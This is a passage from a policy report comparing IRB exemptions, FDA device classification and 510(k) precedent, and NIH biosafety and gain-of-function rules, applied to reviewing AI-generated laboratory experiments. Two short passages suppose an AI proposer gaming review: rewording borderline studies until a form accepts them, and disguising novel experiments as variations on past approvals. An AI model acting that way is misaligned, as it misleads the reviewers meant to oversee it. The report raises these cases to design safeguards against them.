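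Full review is also an imperfect benchmark. *Much Remains for IRBs to Learn About Performance Measurement* (2022) describes a study of 104 protocols approved by 20 IRBs at leading medical centres, in which only 20% of protocols had satisfied all eight Common Rule approval criteria. In 57% of cases, the review had failed to address the comparison of risks and benefits. According to a summary of an HHS advisory meeting, no validated measures of human-subjects protection exist. So researchers can count how often a sorter departs from the rules, but they can't yet say how much each departure reduces protection.

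### One protocol at many hospitals

Different IRBs can put the same study on different tracks, which suggests that the categories are unclear. Relias Media's *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* describes how Elaine Larson and colleagues took one protocol to 68 hospitals. They wanted to study how the working conditions of intensive-care nurses affected safety, using staff surveys and existing patient data. Fourteen hospitals treated the study as exempt and 12 required full review. Most of the others expedited it, which Larson's group considered correct under federal criteria.

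On those figures, two hospitals picked at random would have chosen the same track less than half the time. Some of the difference may reflect local policy, since a hospital can review more heavily than the rules require. Local policy can't explain the 14 exemptions, though, if Larson's group was right about the criteria.

Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval in the Implementation of an Improvement*, found more agreement. In their study, nurses at 14 hospitals used pocket cards to record everyday failures in their work. One hospital relied on the coordinating university's approval. Of the 13 that reviewed the study independently, 11 expedited it and two sent it to the full board, so a random pair of those 13 would have agreed about 72% of the time. All of them had received the same application templates with answers already drafted, which may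 have helped, although the study was also simpler than Larson's.

However, if every IRB copies the same drafted answer, they will all agree even when it is wrong. Since January 2020 the Common Rule has required most US studies with several sites to rely on a single IRB. This saves much duplicated work, but it also removes the disagreements that might have alerted someone to a doubtful case.

Even an expert IRB and the federal regulator can disagree about how much review a project needs. Patel and colleagues recall a well-known dispute over a Michigan project to reduce bloodstream infections. The IRB at Johns Hopkins had exempted the project from further review, but after the results came out, the federal regulator, OHRP, concluded that Hopkins and the participating hospitals should have obtained full IRB approval and patients' consent.

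### How long each track takes

A lighter review track can be slower than a full one. In Larson's survey, the median wait was 30 days for expedited review and 25 for full review, and waits at individual hospitals ranged from one day to 303. Marjorie Speers, who then headed the association that accredits review programmes, suggested that some institutions had too few people doing expedited reviews. She also thought that a reviewer working alone might be less confident about a decision than when sitting on a full board.

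More recent figures look better. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) covers new studies decided in the third quarter of 2026. The median time was 22 days for nine full-board studies, five for 32 expedited ones and seven for 81 exempt ones. A quarter of the exempt studies took longer than about 17 days, compared with 11 for expedited studies. No exempt submission spent any time back with the investigator, so the IRB office accounted for the whole wait.

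A scientist planning a survey can reasonably wait a week for a determination. If every plate needed its own determination, the same wait would be a serious obstacle for a system like the GPT-5 project, which ran about 18 plates in an average week.

For human applicants, preparing the paperwork can take longer than the review. Patel's hospitals took an average of 45 business days to submit an application that was largely written for them, and their IRBs then approved it in about 14. AI could eliminate much of the preparation time. IRBs would then receive applications sooner and in greater numbers, but each would still take as long to review.

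### Where machine-written studies fit

Most of the machine-generated experiments discussed so far have no human subjects, so the exempt categories don't apply to them. But many proposals from an AI system that designed online psychology experiments would easily fit category 3. The regulation's examples of harmless interventions include playing an online game and dividing a small sum of money with someone else. Software could confirm that every subject is an adult who agreed beforehand, that the procedure is on an approved list, and that the database has no field for names. A language model that pre-screens ethics applications might handle the less tidy descriptions.

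The categories don't limit the number of experiments. A thousand short experiments could each qualify as brief and painless even if the same few hundred people took part in all of them. Human investigators rarely run enough studies for this to matter. For machine-written studies, a review body would need running totals for each subject, like the totals for each reagent under a pre-approved range.

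Some conditions depend on what an investigator believes or promises. Category 3 requires that the investigator have no reason to think subjects will find the study offensive or embarrassing. One option under category 4 requires that the investigator will not re-identify anyone. When software writes and runs the study, such a promise gives subjects little protection unless someone also restricts which other datasets the system can reach. A system that can combine many public records may identify people whom a human researcher could not. The Common Rule requires agencies to re-examine what counts as identifiable at least every four years, which is slow compared with how fast AI models improve.

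An exemption also covers only the study as described, and the University of Virginia requires investigators to report any change that would end it. A person who adds a question about drug use to a survey may well realise that the change could affect the exemption. A system that rewrites its survey after every hundred answers could add the same question without anyone seeing it. The exemption determination would therefore have to be repeated for each version, which is practical only if software does it.

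HHS distrusts self-determination because investigators want their studies approved and often don't know the rules. A capable model could easily know the rules, which would prevent many of the honest mistakes that Heath describes. But a system rewarded for getting studies started could use that knowledge to describe a borderline study in whatever terms the form accepts. A web form that gives an immediate answer would make this easier, since the system could try many descriptions before filing one. Designers should log the abandoned descriptions and let reviewers see them.

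Because the list is fixed and institutions may not create their own exempt categories, an IRB cannot easily loosen the Common Rule. Nor can it use its experience to exempt more work. Even after reviewing ten thousand harmless versions of one machine-written experiment, an IRB could not exempt the next version unless it already fitted a category or the federal agencies added one.

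## Sorting by risk class and precedent, as medical-device regulation does

Once the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has experience with a type of medical device, it can exempt later devices of that type from review, which an IRB cannot do with studies. It also accepts arguments from precedent, so a new device can reach the market because it closely resembles an old one. Both powers would suit a review body that receives thousands of proposals for near-identical experiments, but both have let faulty devices through. Researchers have used FDA's recall records to study how often this happens.

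### Three classes of device

FDA assigns each type of device to one of three classes. The shares in the table come from *How is My Medical Device Classified?*, an FDA training module by Piermatteo.

| Class | What FDA requires | Usual route to market | Examples | Share of device types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | General controls, such as registration, proper labelling and injury reports | 93% of types are exempt from premarket notification | Manual stethoscope, elastic bandage | 35% |
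| II | General controls, and often special controls such as a performance standard or required tests | Premarket notification, though some types are exempt | Electronic stethoscope, powered wheelchair | 53% |
| III | General controls and premarket approval | Premarket approval, the most demanding application | Pacemaker, mechanical heart valve | 9% |

The other 3% are types sold before 1976 that FDA has not yet classified. Exempt class I types make up about a third of all device types. Chen (2026), in *FDA Medical Device Product Codes*, analysed the 7,075 product codes in FDA's database and found similar shares, with 34% in class I, 51% in class II and 7.5% in class III. An FDA consumer page still gives 47%, 43% and 10%, but those figures date from April 2002 or earlier.

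The legal definitions in FDA's February notice on exemptions (FDA, 2026) depend on how much FDA knows about a device as well as how dangerous it is. A device belongs in class III if FDA knows too little to write adequate controls for it and it also supports life, is very important for preventing impairment of health, or might pose an unreasonable risk. A device FDA knows equally little about goes in class I if the stakes are low. A fairly dangerous device can be in class II if FDA knows enough to specify the precautions.

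A committee could treat experiments the same way. Heating a flammable solvent is dangerous, but chemists know the precautions, and a lighter track could require them in writing. A new compound that might be toxic would need full review until someone knew what precautions to take.

### Finding a device's class

A manufacturer starts by matching its product to an official description. FDA's *Device Classification Panels* reports more than 1,700 device types, and the regulation for each type gives its intended use and class. Piermatteo gives the example of the stethoscope regulation, which covers four kinds of product. A manual stethoscope is in class I and exempt from review before sale, an electronic one is in class II and needs that review, and a lung sound monitor is in class II but exempt. The match has to be exact, because sorting by the word "stethoscope" alone would put some of these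 products on the wrong review track.

If the device type is exempt, the manufacturer has to check whether its own version differs in a way that voids the exemption. FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification Requirements; Class I Devices* (2001) names two such differences, in intended use and in fundamental technology. FDA can also exempt only part of a type. Chen's *FDA 510(k) Exemptions for Class II Devices in 2026* (2026) describes an exemption for electronic stethoscopes that only amplify, filter and transfer sound. A stethoscope with software that detects heart murmurs would still need review.

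Most class II devices need a premarket notification, usually called a 510(k) after the section of the law requiring it. The manufacturer names a predicate, an earlier device legally on the market, and argues that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use, but their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and evidence shows the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. This evidence often consists of bench tests, whereas premarket approval requires a clinical trial, according to *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021).

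Substantial equivalence is a relative standard, so an unsafe device can pass if its predicate is equally unsafe. According to *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a finding of equivalence supports only the conclusion that the new device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate.

According to FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification*, a device automatically starts in class III if its type was not on the market before 1976 and it has no suitable predicate. This applies however harmless the device looks. The manufacturer can then seek premarket approval or make a De Novo request, which asks FDA to place a novel device of low or moderate risk in class I or II. If FDA agrees, it writes a regulation for the new type and other manufacturers can use the device as a predicate, so one careful review determines the track for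 every later device of that type.

### Exempting more types over time

A 2016 law requires FDA to publish, at least once every five years, lists of class II device types that no longer need a 510(k), and to take public comments on them. In deciding what to exempt, FDA considers whether the type has a significant history of misleading claims or inherent risks, whether people already know which characteristics make it safe and effective, and whether changes to the device would probably alter its class. It also considers whether users would notice a harmful change before it hurt anyone, or whether such a change would add little risk.

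That last question is worth asking about experiments. A scientist at the bench may notice that a mixture is warmer than usual and stop. In an unattended laboratory, the experiment would continue unless someone had fitted a sensor and programmed the software to respond to its readings.

FDA has used this power unevenly. It exempted 336 class II product codes in July 2017 and only 27 more by October 2026, apart from those that manufacturers petitioned for, according to its *Class I and Class II Device Exemptions*. In 2021, as Chen recounts, HHS withdrew a proposal to exempt 84 device types because the notice contained errors and the technology for many of the types, particularly software, was not yet well established.

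Review bodies for experiments would have less experience to draw on than device regulators do. Thousands of patients may use one type of device, and manufacturers have to report injuries and deaths, whereas an experiment may run once, in one laboratory, with no duty to report a near miss. If nobody records accidents, ten thousand cleared experiments without a recorded accident are weak grounds for an exemption.

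### Recalls on the two main routes

Many studies of device safety have looked only at recalled devices. The review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* describes one that examined 113 high-risk recalls from 2005 to 2009. FDA had cleared 80 of the devices (71%) through 510(k), and another eight (7%) had been exempt. But such counts are a poor measure of risk, because far more devices go through 510(k) than through premarket approval.

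Dubin and colleagues instead started with all 28,556 devices that entered the market by either route from 2008 to 2017 and followed them through 2019. The FDA numbers recall classes in the opposite order from device classes, so a class I recall is the most serious.

| | 510(k) | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
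| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Dubin and colleagues found that, after adjusting for time on the market, devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall risk of 510(k) devices and 7.3 times the risk of a class I recall. An earlier study had found that recall risk was 11.5 times higher for 510(k) devices. Dubin and colleagues suspect that some earlier studies counted every approved modification as a separate device, which would make recalls of premarket-approved devices look much rarer than they are.

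These results suggest that the classes put devices in roughly the right order of risk. They do not mean that heavier review makes devices more dangerous, because Class III devices are riskier to begin with, and FDA more often requires further studies of them after approval, which can reveal faults. The comparison also cannot show how much harm premarket approval prevents, because nobody sent comparable devices through both routes.

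The same figures give a crude estimate of sensitivity. If premarket approval counts as a flag and a class I recall as proof of a hazard, FDA flagged 16 of 232 hazardous devices, or 7%, while flagging 1.1% of all devices. This estimate is unfair to FDA because a 510(k) is itself a review, and because some recalls come from manufacturing faults that no reviewer could have foreseen. Even so, a track that handles 99% of the cases can produce most of the serious failures while having a low failure rate.

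Full review also misses many problems. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes a study by Maryam Mooghali and colleagues of 193 high-risk treatment devices that won premarket approval from 2014 to 2023. By July 2025, 35% had been subject to a serious recall, typically 2.6 years after approval. The main clinical studies typically lasted six to nine months. Most of the recalls had causes that predated sale, such as a design flaw, but the trials were too short or too small to reveal them. Few features of the devices or their trials predicted recalls.

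### When the precedent was faulty

Manufacturers may use a device that has had a class I recall as a predicate for a new one. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44%) had a predicate with a class I recall of its own. Devices that had used recalled ones as predicates were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a class I recall themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

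A larger study, *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023), used software to extract the predicates from the public documents of 35,176 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 11.4% of these devices. The chance of recall was about nine percentage points higher for devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls than for devices that cited none. Only 0.8% of devices cited three or more such predicates, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from 3 to 16 points. Recalls were also somewhat more common when a device cited more predicates and somewhat less common when its newest predicate was relatively old.

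Neither study proves that a faulty predicate caused the later recall. A careless manufacturer, or a type of device that is hard to make safely, could also explain why both devices were recalled. The cause matters for deciding whether to ban recalled predicates, but not for sorting proposals, because a precedent that had problems is a reason to flag a proposal whatever the cause.

One weak precedent can also support many approvals. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identified 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants, and found no public clinical data for any of them. One of these meshes, on sale since before 1976, had 183 descendants. If approvals of machine-generated experiments relied on precedent, a popular early approval could easily have thousands of descendants.

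Precedent may be especially unreliable for new software. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of 950 devices that FDA had authorised by November 2024, notes that nearly all such devices reach the market through 510(k), which requires no prospective testing on people. According to the American Hospital Association's summary of the results, *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, only 60 of the devices had recalls, but about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalls involved products without clinical validation.

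### The ancestry of a hip implant

Metal-on-metal hip implants have a metal ball that moves in a metal socket. Wear releases metal particles that can damage the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled its ASR model in 2010, after a registry in England and Wales showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

Metal-on-metal hips were rightly placed in class III, but FDA did not require premarket approval applications for metal-on-metal total hips until 2016. Manufacturers had sold metal-on-metal hips before 1976, and FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* explains that a class III device of such an old type needs only a 510(k), a lighter review, until FDA calls for premarket approval applications. Other types of class III device also avoided premarket approval. According to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, FDA cleared 228 class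 III submissions through the 510(k) process from 2003 to 2007.

In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ASR implant's predicates back more than five decades, through dozens of earlier devices. Manufacturers had changed the size of the ball, the shape of the cup and how the parts were fixed in place, usually a little at a time. The ASR combined a large metal ball with an unusually shallow cup. Its parts resembled ones surgeons already used, but no clinical trial had tested that combination before it went on sale.

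The case involves two problems, drift and recombination. In drift, a device that differs slightly from its predicate may differ greatly from the predicate's own ancestors. In recombination, a manufacturer takes one feature from each of several predicates and produces a device unlike any of them. The larger recall study is consistent with the second problem, and Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) makes the connection, noting that unusual combinations of devices can affect safety in unexpected ways.

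The ASR also shows that recall counts can mislead. Dubin and colleagues note that its recall was only class II, although the device did much more damage to public health than a surgical stapler whose recall was class I. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body to the US government, reviewed the 510(k) process after 35 years and recommended phasing it out. FDA kept it, and manufacturers still use it for most of the devices that need review.

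### What the lighter route saves

In the period that Dubin and colleagues studied, FDA cleared about 2,825 devices a year through 510(k) and gave premarket approval to 31 a year. At that pace, one year of 510(k) devices would take about 91 years to go through premarket approval. Even if FDA hired more reviewers, manufacturers would have to run thousands of clinical trials, many on minor variations of familiar products.

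Chen gives the standard fees for fiscal 2026 and FDA's targets for review time.

| Route | Standard fee | Target for review |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $26,067 | 90 days |
| De Novo | $173,782 | 150 days |
| Premarket approval | $579,272 | 180 days |

A 510(k) often takes longer in practice, about 120 to 150 days, and a clinical trial can cost far more than any of these fees. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, who worked on the larger recall study, told Medical Xpress that the 510(k) process energises innovation and competition, and she favoured adding guidance on the riskier characteristics over abolishing the route. The benefit to patients is harder to establish than the savings in time and money, partly because few devices have published evidence. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites a random sample of 1,000 devices cleared through 510(k),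 of which only 17.5% had published research.

The fees also affect what manufacturers say about their products. A De Novo request costs nearly seven times as much as a 510(k), and *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* (Pai, 2021) describes the De Novo process as cumbersome and slow. A manufacturer with a somewhat novel device therefore has good reason to look for even a distant predicate before admitting that it has none.

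### Agreeing to changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer modify a device without a new submission if FDA has already agreed to the changes and to how the manufacturer will test them. Congress gave FDA explicit authority for such plans in December 2022. They are especially useful for AI software, which a manufacturer may want to retrain several times a year.

Under FDA's guidance for AI software, a manufacturer's plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that looks for wrist fractures in X-rays of adults. Its plan might let it release versions retrained on new images from the same models of scanner, as long as each version still finds at least 92% of the fractures in a fixed test set. The company could not release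 a version for children under this plan, however well it performed, because the plan covers only adults.

A pre-approved range for experiments limits materials and quantities in much the same way. A change plan adds a required test and a consequence for failing it, which would help when the proposer changes. For example, after the GPT-5 project team gave the model internet access, a plan could have required a person to read a trial batch of its designs before the robots ran any.

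The law on these plans also addresses drift. If a later device uses the fracture software as a predicate, FDA must compare that device with the version originally cleared, before any changes under the plan. The company can therefore keep improving its product without the improvements becoming a new starting point for later devices. The plans are too recent to have much of a recall record, so their effect on safety is still largely unknown.

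### New types of experiment and long chains of precedent

A review body for experiments could adopt the FDA's default that a new type of device starts in the highest risk class. Any proposal with a material, procedure or purpose that the committee had not yet assigned to a lighter track would go to full review. In the GPT-5 project, the new reagents and the twelve extra proteins would have triggered this rule. A sorter can apply the rule without understanding the hazard, because it only has to check the proposal against a list.

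The default adds to the committee's load. If 1% of the 100,000 proposals in the earlier example contained something unlisted, the committee would receive 1,000 cases but have places for only 500. But many of those proposals would probably share the same few new reagents. The committee could rule on each reagent once and attach conditions, as the FDA does for a whole device type after a De Novo request.

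Proposers must also have little to gain from hiding novelty. If variations on approved experiments start weeks sooner than new experiments, an AI system has a reason to present everything as a variation, and it can search every past approval for a resemblance much faster than a manufacturer can. The sorter should therefore compare the materials and steps the robots will use with those in past approvals, and give little weight to the proposer's account of what the experiment resembles.

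Chains of precedent need a limit as well. Suppose software clears any experiment whose reagent concentration is within 10% of that in an approved one. After twenty approvals, the concentration could be 6.7 times the original (1.1²⁰), although no single step looked important. Twenty generations of a medical device might take decades, but an automated laboratory could run twenty rounds in a few weeks. To prevent this drift, the software should compare each proposal with the last experiment the full committee reviewed, so that the concentration is never more than 10% from one the committee has considered.

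An experiment that takes its reagents from one precedent and its heating step from another should count as new, because a rule against drift would not catch recombination. Devices with older predicates tended to have fewer recalls, which is also a reason to wait before treating a cleared experiment as a precedent, at least until someone has run it and checked what happened. If a precedent later causes an accident, the review body will need to find every approval that relied on it and suspend those still running. Researchers had to reconstruct the ancestry of medical devices from old submissions, and some of the documents were missing. A laboratory's software could record each experiment's precedents when it files the proposal.

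## Sorting by agent and possible consequence, as laboratory biosafety review does

Laboratory biosafety review starts with the organism and how much harm it can do to people. NIH's draft biosafety policy, published in August 2026, sorts a proposal mainly by the agent it uses and what the laboratory will do with it. The July 2026 US policy on high-risk life sciences research sorts by what an experiment might produce, whichever agent it starts with. Software could answer many of the NIH draft's questions from the text of a proposal, but the July policy requires someone to predict a result.

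### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Risk groups rank biological agents from 1 to 4. Group 1 (RG1) contains organisms that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and group 4 contains agents, such as Ebola virus, that cause severe disease with few treatments. The ranking depends on how ill people become, how readily the agent spreads, how small a dose can infect them and whether vaccines or drugs exist. Biosafety levels (BSL), also numbered 1 to 4, describe the laboratory, including its ventilation, equipment and working practices.

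The two numbers often match, but they measure different things. NIH explains that work with an RG3 agent often belongs in a BSL-3 laboratory but may need a higher or lower level, depending on the procedure and any genetic changes to the agent. People still confuse the two scales. NIH's *UMB summary* (2026) records a request from the biosafety committee at the University of Maryland, Baltimore, that the policy use only one of the terms.

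A sorter that confused an agent's risk group (RG) with the laboratory's biosafety level (BSL) could make a serious mistake. If it flagged only proposals for BSL-3 laboratories, it would clear a proposal to handle an RG3 agent at BSL-2, which a committee would want to review.

### The NIH Guidelines

The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, introduced nearly 50 years ago, cover research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, so a proposal's technique determines whether it needs review. They can cover putting a harmless gene into a common laboratory strain of *E. coli*, but may not cover work on a dangerous virus in its natural form.

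Within that scope, the Guidelines exempt some experiments and let others begin once the investigator has notified the IBC. The rest need the IBC's approval, and a few also need NIH's. Comparing the old and proposed rules, NIH (2026) notes that an IBC must also get NIH's approval before lowering containment for any project. There is no expedited track, even for uncontroversial experiments.

### What one person could approve under the draft

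The draft would extend review to natural pathogens, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that can spread and cause brain disease), and would drop genetically modified plants. It would apply to all biomedical laboratory research at any institution that receives NIH money. Committees would have more to review, but the Baltimore committee told NIH that delegated review could greatly reduce the extra burden. NIH included delegated review as the lightest of three categories.

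| Who must approve | Main types of research |
|---|---|
| NIH and the IBC | Emerging, novel or animal-borne agents with no official risk group or containment level; first requests to handle an RG3 or RG4 agent at lower containment |
| The IBC | Natural RG3 and RG4 agents; most other genetically modified organisms; prions and the most dangerous toxins; trials that give people products able to shed, replicate or integrate into their DNA |
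| One IBC member or a subgroup | Natural RG2 agents; modified RG1 agents; low-risk genes in plasmids or disabled viruses; well-characterised cell lines; other toxins; minor amendments |

Natural RG1 agents are outside the policy, so work with them needs no approval and nobody has to confirm that it qualifies.

The categories overlap, which could cause software to misclassify proposals. The middle category covers only research that the others do not specify, and the least strict includes research with plasmids (small rings of DNA) that carry a harmless marker gene. If a laboratory proposed putting such a plasmid into the tuberculosis bacterium, an RG3 agent, to make it glow, a program that followed the text literally could send the proposal to a single committee member. NIH is very unlikely to have intended that, and a biosafety officer would probably notice. An automated sorter would need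 an explicit rule to place each proposal in the strictest category it matches.

The delegate can refer cases to the full IBC and must tell the committee of each approval when granting it. The committee then receives a full report at its next meeting, for minutes that the institution has to publish. Other members could therefore catch a false clearance within weeks, although the experiment might have started by then. To do so, they would have to read the list of decisions, which would run to about 100 at each monthly meeting if the hundred GPT-5-sized projects in the earlier example involved biohazards.

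NIH has not specified whether a delegate may refuse a proposal, a power that IRB rules reserve for the full committee. It also has not specified who assigns a proposal to a category. The investigator makes an initial risk assessment and the IBC or its delegate makes an independent one, but someone has to choose the category before it is clear whether the IBC or its delegate should make the independent assessment.

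An approval could last up to three years, but the investigator would need a new one for any change that might affect the safety assessment. Each review would therefore cover a whole project, much like the review of a campaign with a pre-approved range. A self-driving laboratory could run thousands of experiments under one approval, as long as something checked each new design for such changes.

The draft also makes some use of precedent. Once NIH agrees that laboratories can handle a weakened RG3 or RG4 agent at lower containment, it publishes the decision, and IBCs can then approve such work themselves. FDA's De Novo decisions similarly save later applicants work. But NIH has not said how closely a later strain must resemble the one it approved, so approvals could drift as they did for hip implants.

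### Agents that are on no list

Under the draft, an agent that isn't listed in groups 2 to 4 does not default to group 1. The investigator and the IBC must assess it from its known and potential properties and its relationship to listed agents. If it is emerging, novel or animal-borne, and has no entry in the standard US biosafety handbook, NIH must also approve the work. The handbook is only advisory, as Lingenfelter (2026) points out in *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook*, but the draft would give it more force, because a missing entry could mean that a proposal needs NIH approval.

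This default is less strict than the FDA's for new types of device, but it still forbids software from treating an empty result from an organism lookup as a clearance, which is an easy programming error to make.

NIH defines a novel agent as one that does not exist in nature and was deliberately designed, and its examples include organisms made with both synthetic biology and AI. Under the draft, investigators and committees reviewing an organism with genetic sequences from several sources would have to consider the risk group of each source, what each sequence might do, and whether the sequences might be more dangerous in combination. They would start by assuming that every sequence works as it did in its original host, and would have to account for the highest risk group among the sources. The draft would therefore guard against recombination better than the device rules do.

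Looking up an agent's risk group is the easiest part of this analysis to automate, but AI design makes it less useful. A protein that a model has designed from scratch may have no natural source and so no risk group to look up, which leaves the reviewer to rely on a prediction of what the protein does. NIH's definition of a toxin covers harmful proteins and peptides "produced by living organisms", which, read literally, excludes a designed protein that no organism has ever made. A laboratory could make such a protein in a cell-free mixture like the one in the GPT-5 project, so the work would not fall under the policy through the use of living cells either.

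The draft does better with gradual changes. Its definition of genetic modification includes stable changes that come from passaging, or growing an agent through repeated generations. In the earlier example, a laboratory grows bacteria, tests a drug on them and keeps the survivors. If the bacterium was a natural RG2 agent, one committee member could approve the growing and the testing, but keeping the survivors for further work would probably count as making a modified RG2 agent and need the full committee. This safeguard works only if the last proposal makes clear that the bacteria are survivors.

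### What biosafety specialists asked for

The comment period on the draft closed on 19 October, and NIH had not published a final policy by early December 2026. The rules would take effect six months after the final version appears, so delegated review could not begin until June 2027 even if NIH published it in December.

NIH's web page on the reforms, *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, says the agency considered more than 200 comments while writing the draft. NIH's *NESBR Summary* (2026) records support for delegated review of some research and a view that RG3 and RG4 agents need full committee review. Participants also described RG2 as a large continuum and warned that full review of all of it might add to the burden. NIH responded by splitting RG2 according to whether the agent has been modified.

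ABSA International (2026), the association of biosafety professionals, proposed a different split. In its middle tier, a designated committee member would review well-characterised work with Risk Group 2 (RG2) materials, including some genetic modification, using criteria set by each institution. Full review would cover RG2 agents and procedures that the committee does not commonly see, and all research with organisms resistant to several drugs.

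MRSA is a naturally occurring bacterium that resists many antibiotics. It is an RG2 agent, so one member could approve a study of it under NIH's draft, but ABSA's scheme would send the study to the whole committee. ABSA has the better case here, since resistance, whether natural or created in a laboratory, makes an accidental infection harder to treat. But if every institution wrote its own criteria, IBCs might well disagree about the same proposal as often as the 68 hospitals did about the nursing study.

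One respondent to an ABSA survey proposed removing this discretion with a national online tool. Researchers would enter an agent's properties, and the tool would return a mandatory minimum biosafety level, ending the "negotiation" between scientists and managers. The proposal attracted little visible support from other members, but of these comments it comes closest to describing an automated sorter. Another respondent wanted risk groups to be one input to the assessment rather than its main basis.

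Others disagreed about the scope of review. Biosafety Now, which campaigns for stricter oversight, asked for universal rules with the force of law, according to NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026). In NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026), members of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) instead suggested giving institutional biosafety officers more power in place of some NIH approvals. They also thought that some toxin experiments belonged under chemical safety. The draft lets one member approve work with most toxins, but whether it applies still depends on NIH funding.

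### From attestation to federal board

The July policy follows the possible result instead of the agent. It lists seven outcomes:

- making an agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- making it resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

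Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function work if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The government will not fund it. Research that "could potentially" do so is a possible case, which the government may fund after a review. The sorting has five steps:

1. Before applying for federal money, the investigator decides whether the proposal meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing.
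2. If it might, the investigator and the institution's review entity write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before submitting the proposal.
3. An official at the institution certifies the application. The funding agency then checks the attestations on every proposal it is considering, including those that declared no concern.
4. If the agency is considering a possible case for funding, the investigator and the review entity prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk.
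5. A single independent federal board reviews these and makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable, and the agency decides.

The board cannot permit dangerous work on the grounds that its benefits are large, as an IRB sometimes can. The plan has to change the experiment so that it no longer risks crossing the line. An "expedited" review takes 30 days or less, but is only for emergencies and matters critical to national security. Unlike an IRB's expedited review, it is faster than the ordinary review but no lighter.

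The investigator, who has the most to lose from a delay, makes the first sorting decision. HHS advises against letting investigators make that decision for exempt studies of human subjects. In laboratory biosafety review, the agency's check, possible random audits and the threat of losing funding encourage investigators to be honest. They may also lead a nervous investigator to declare a harmless project, or to drop it before applying.

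A ninety-day wait is reasonable for a grant that will run for several years, but it is half the length of the whole GPT-5 project. An automated laboratory that had to stop for the board between rounds would lose most of its speed.

### Too loose and too strict

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of risky pathogen research, says in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that implementation of the new U.S. policy could be anything from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy aims to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

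The policy's wording supports Lipsitch's complaint. It refers to a "substantial risk" of an outcome, and to research that "could potentially" lead to one or "has the potential" to do so. The government defines only the last phrase. It means that relevant experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy gives no number for any of these terms. If an investigator thinks a mutation has a 2% chance of helping a virus to spread, one reviewer could call that non-trivial and another highly unlikely, and both would be following the policy.

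In 2025, following an order from President Trump, the US government halted 40 projects as possible dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives some idea of how a strict reading works. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Critics object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the halted work was on antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen.

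The antibody studies seem to have been flagged by mistake, but the tuberculosis projects are harder to judge. One common way to learn how a tuberculosis drug works is to grow bacteria that survive it and look for the mutation responsible. That fits the policy's wording on resistance to treatment, and it also undermines the argument that the disease is treatable, at least with that drug. Whether such a strain could cause significant harm to society depends on details such as which drug it resists, which other drugs still work and how well the laboratory contains it. A reviewer could check these details for each project, which a pause on all of them does not do.

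Even if all 20 or so tuberculosis projects were harmless, the sorter's specificity could be excellent. If, for illustration, agencies had screened 20,000 projects, 20 false flags would mean a specificity of 99.9%, although half the flagged projects would be harmless. The burden falls on a few laboratories and can be heavy. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, traces the pause to June 2025, so these projects had been waiting about a year when the July policy came out. They were to stay on hold until NIH set its own requirements for implementing the policy.

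The government argues that the benefits of some life sciences research clearly do not outweigh its risks, and that nobody should do such work anywhere. The policy replaces rules built around a limited list of pathogens. It still allows the development of essential medical products and defences against biological weapons, and directs reviewers to weigh the value of research that contributes to them.

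Mirror organisms are the best argument for moving away from lists. These microbes would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that natural life uses, and in theory they could threaten all life on Earth. Nobody has made one, so no list of known pathogens would include them, but a rule based on consequences can cover them. The policy gives their creation as an example of making an agent more harmful. Scientists disagree about whether a ban makes sense at this stage.

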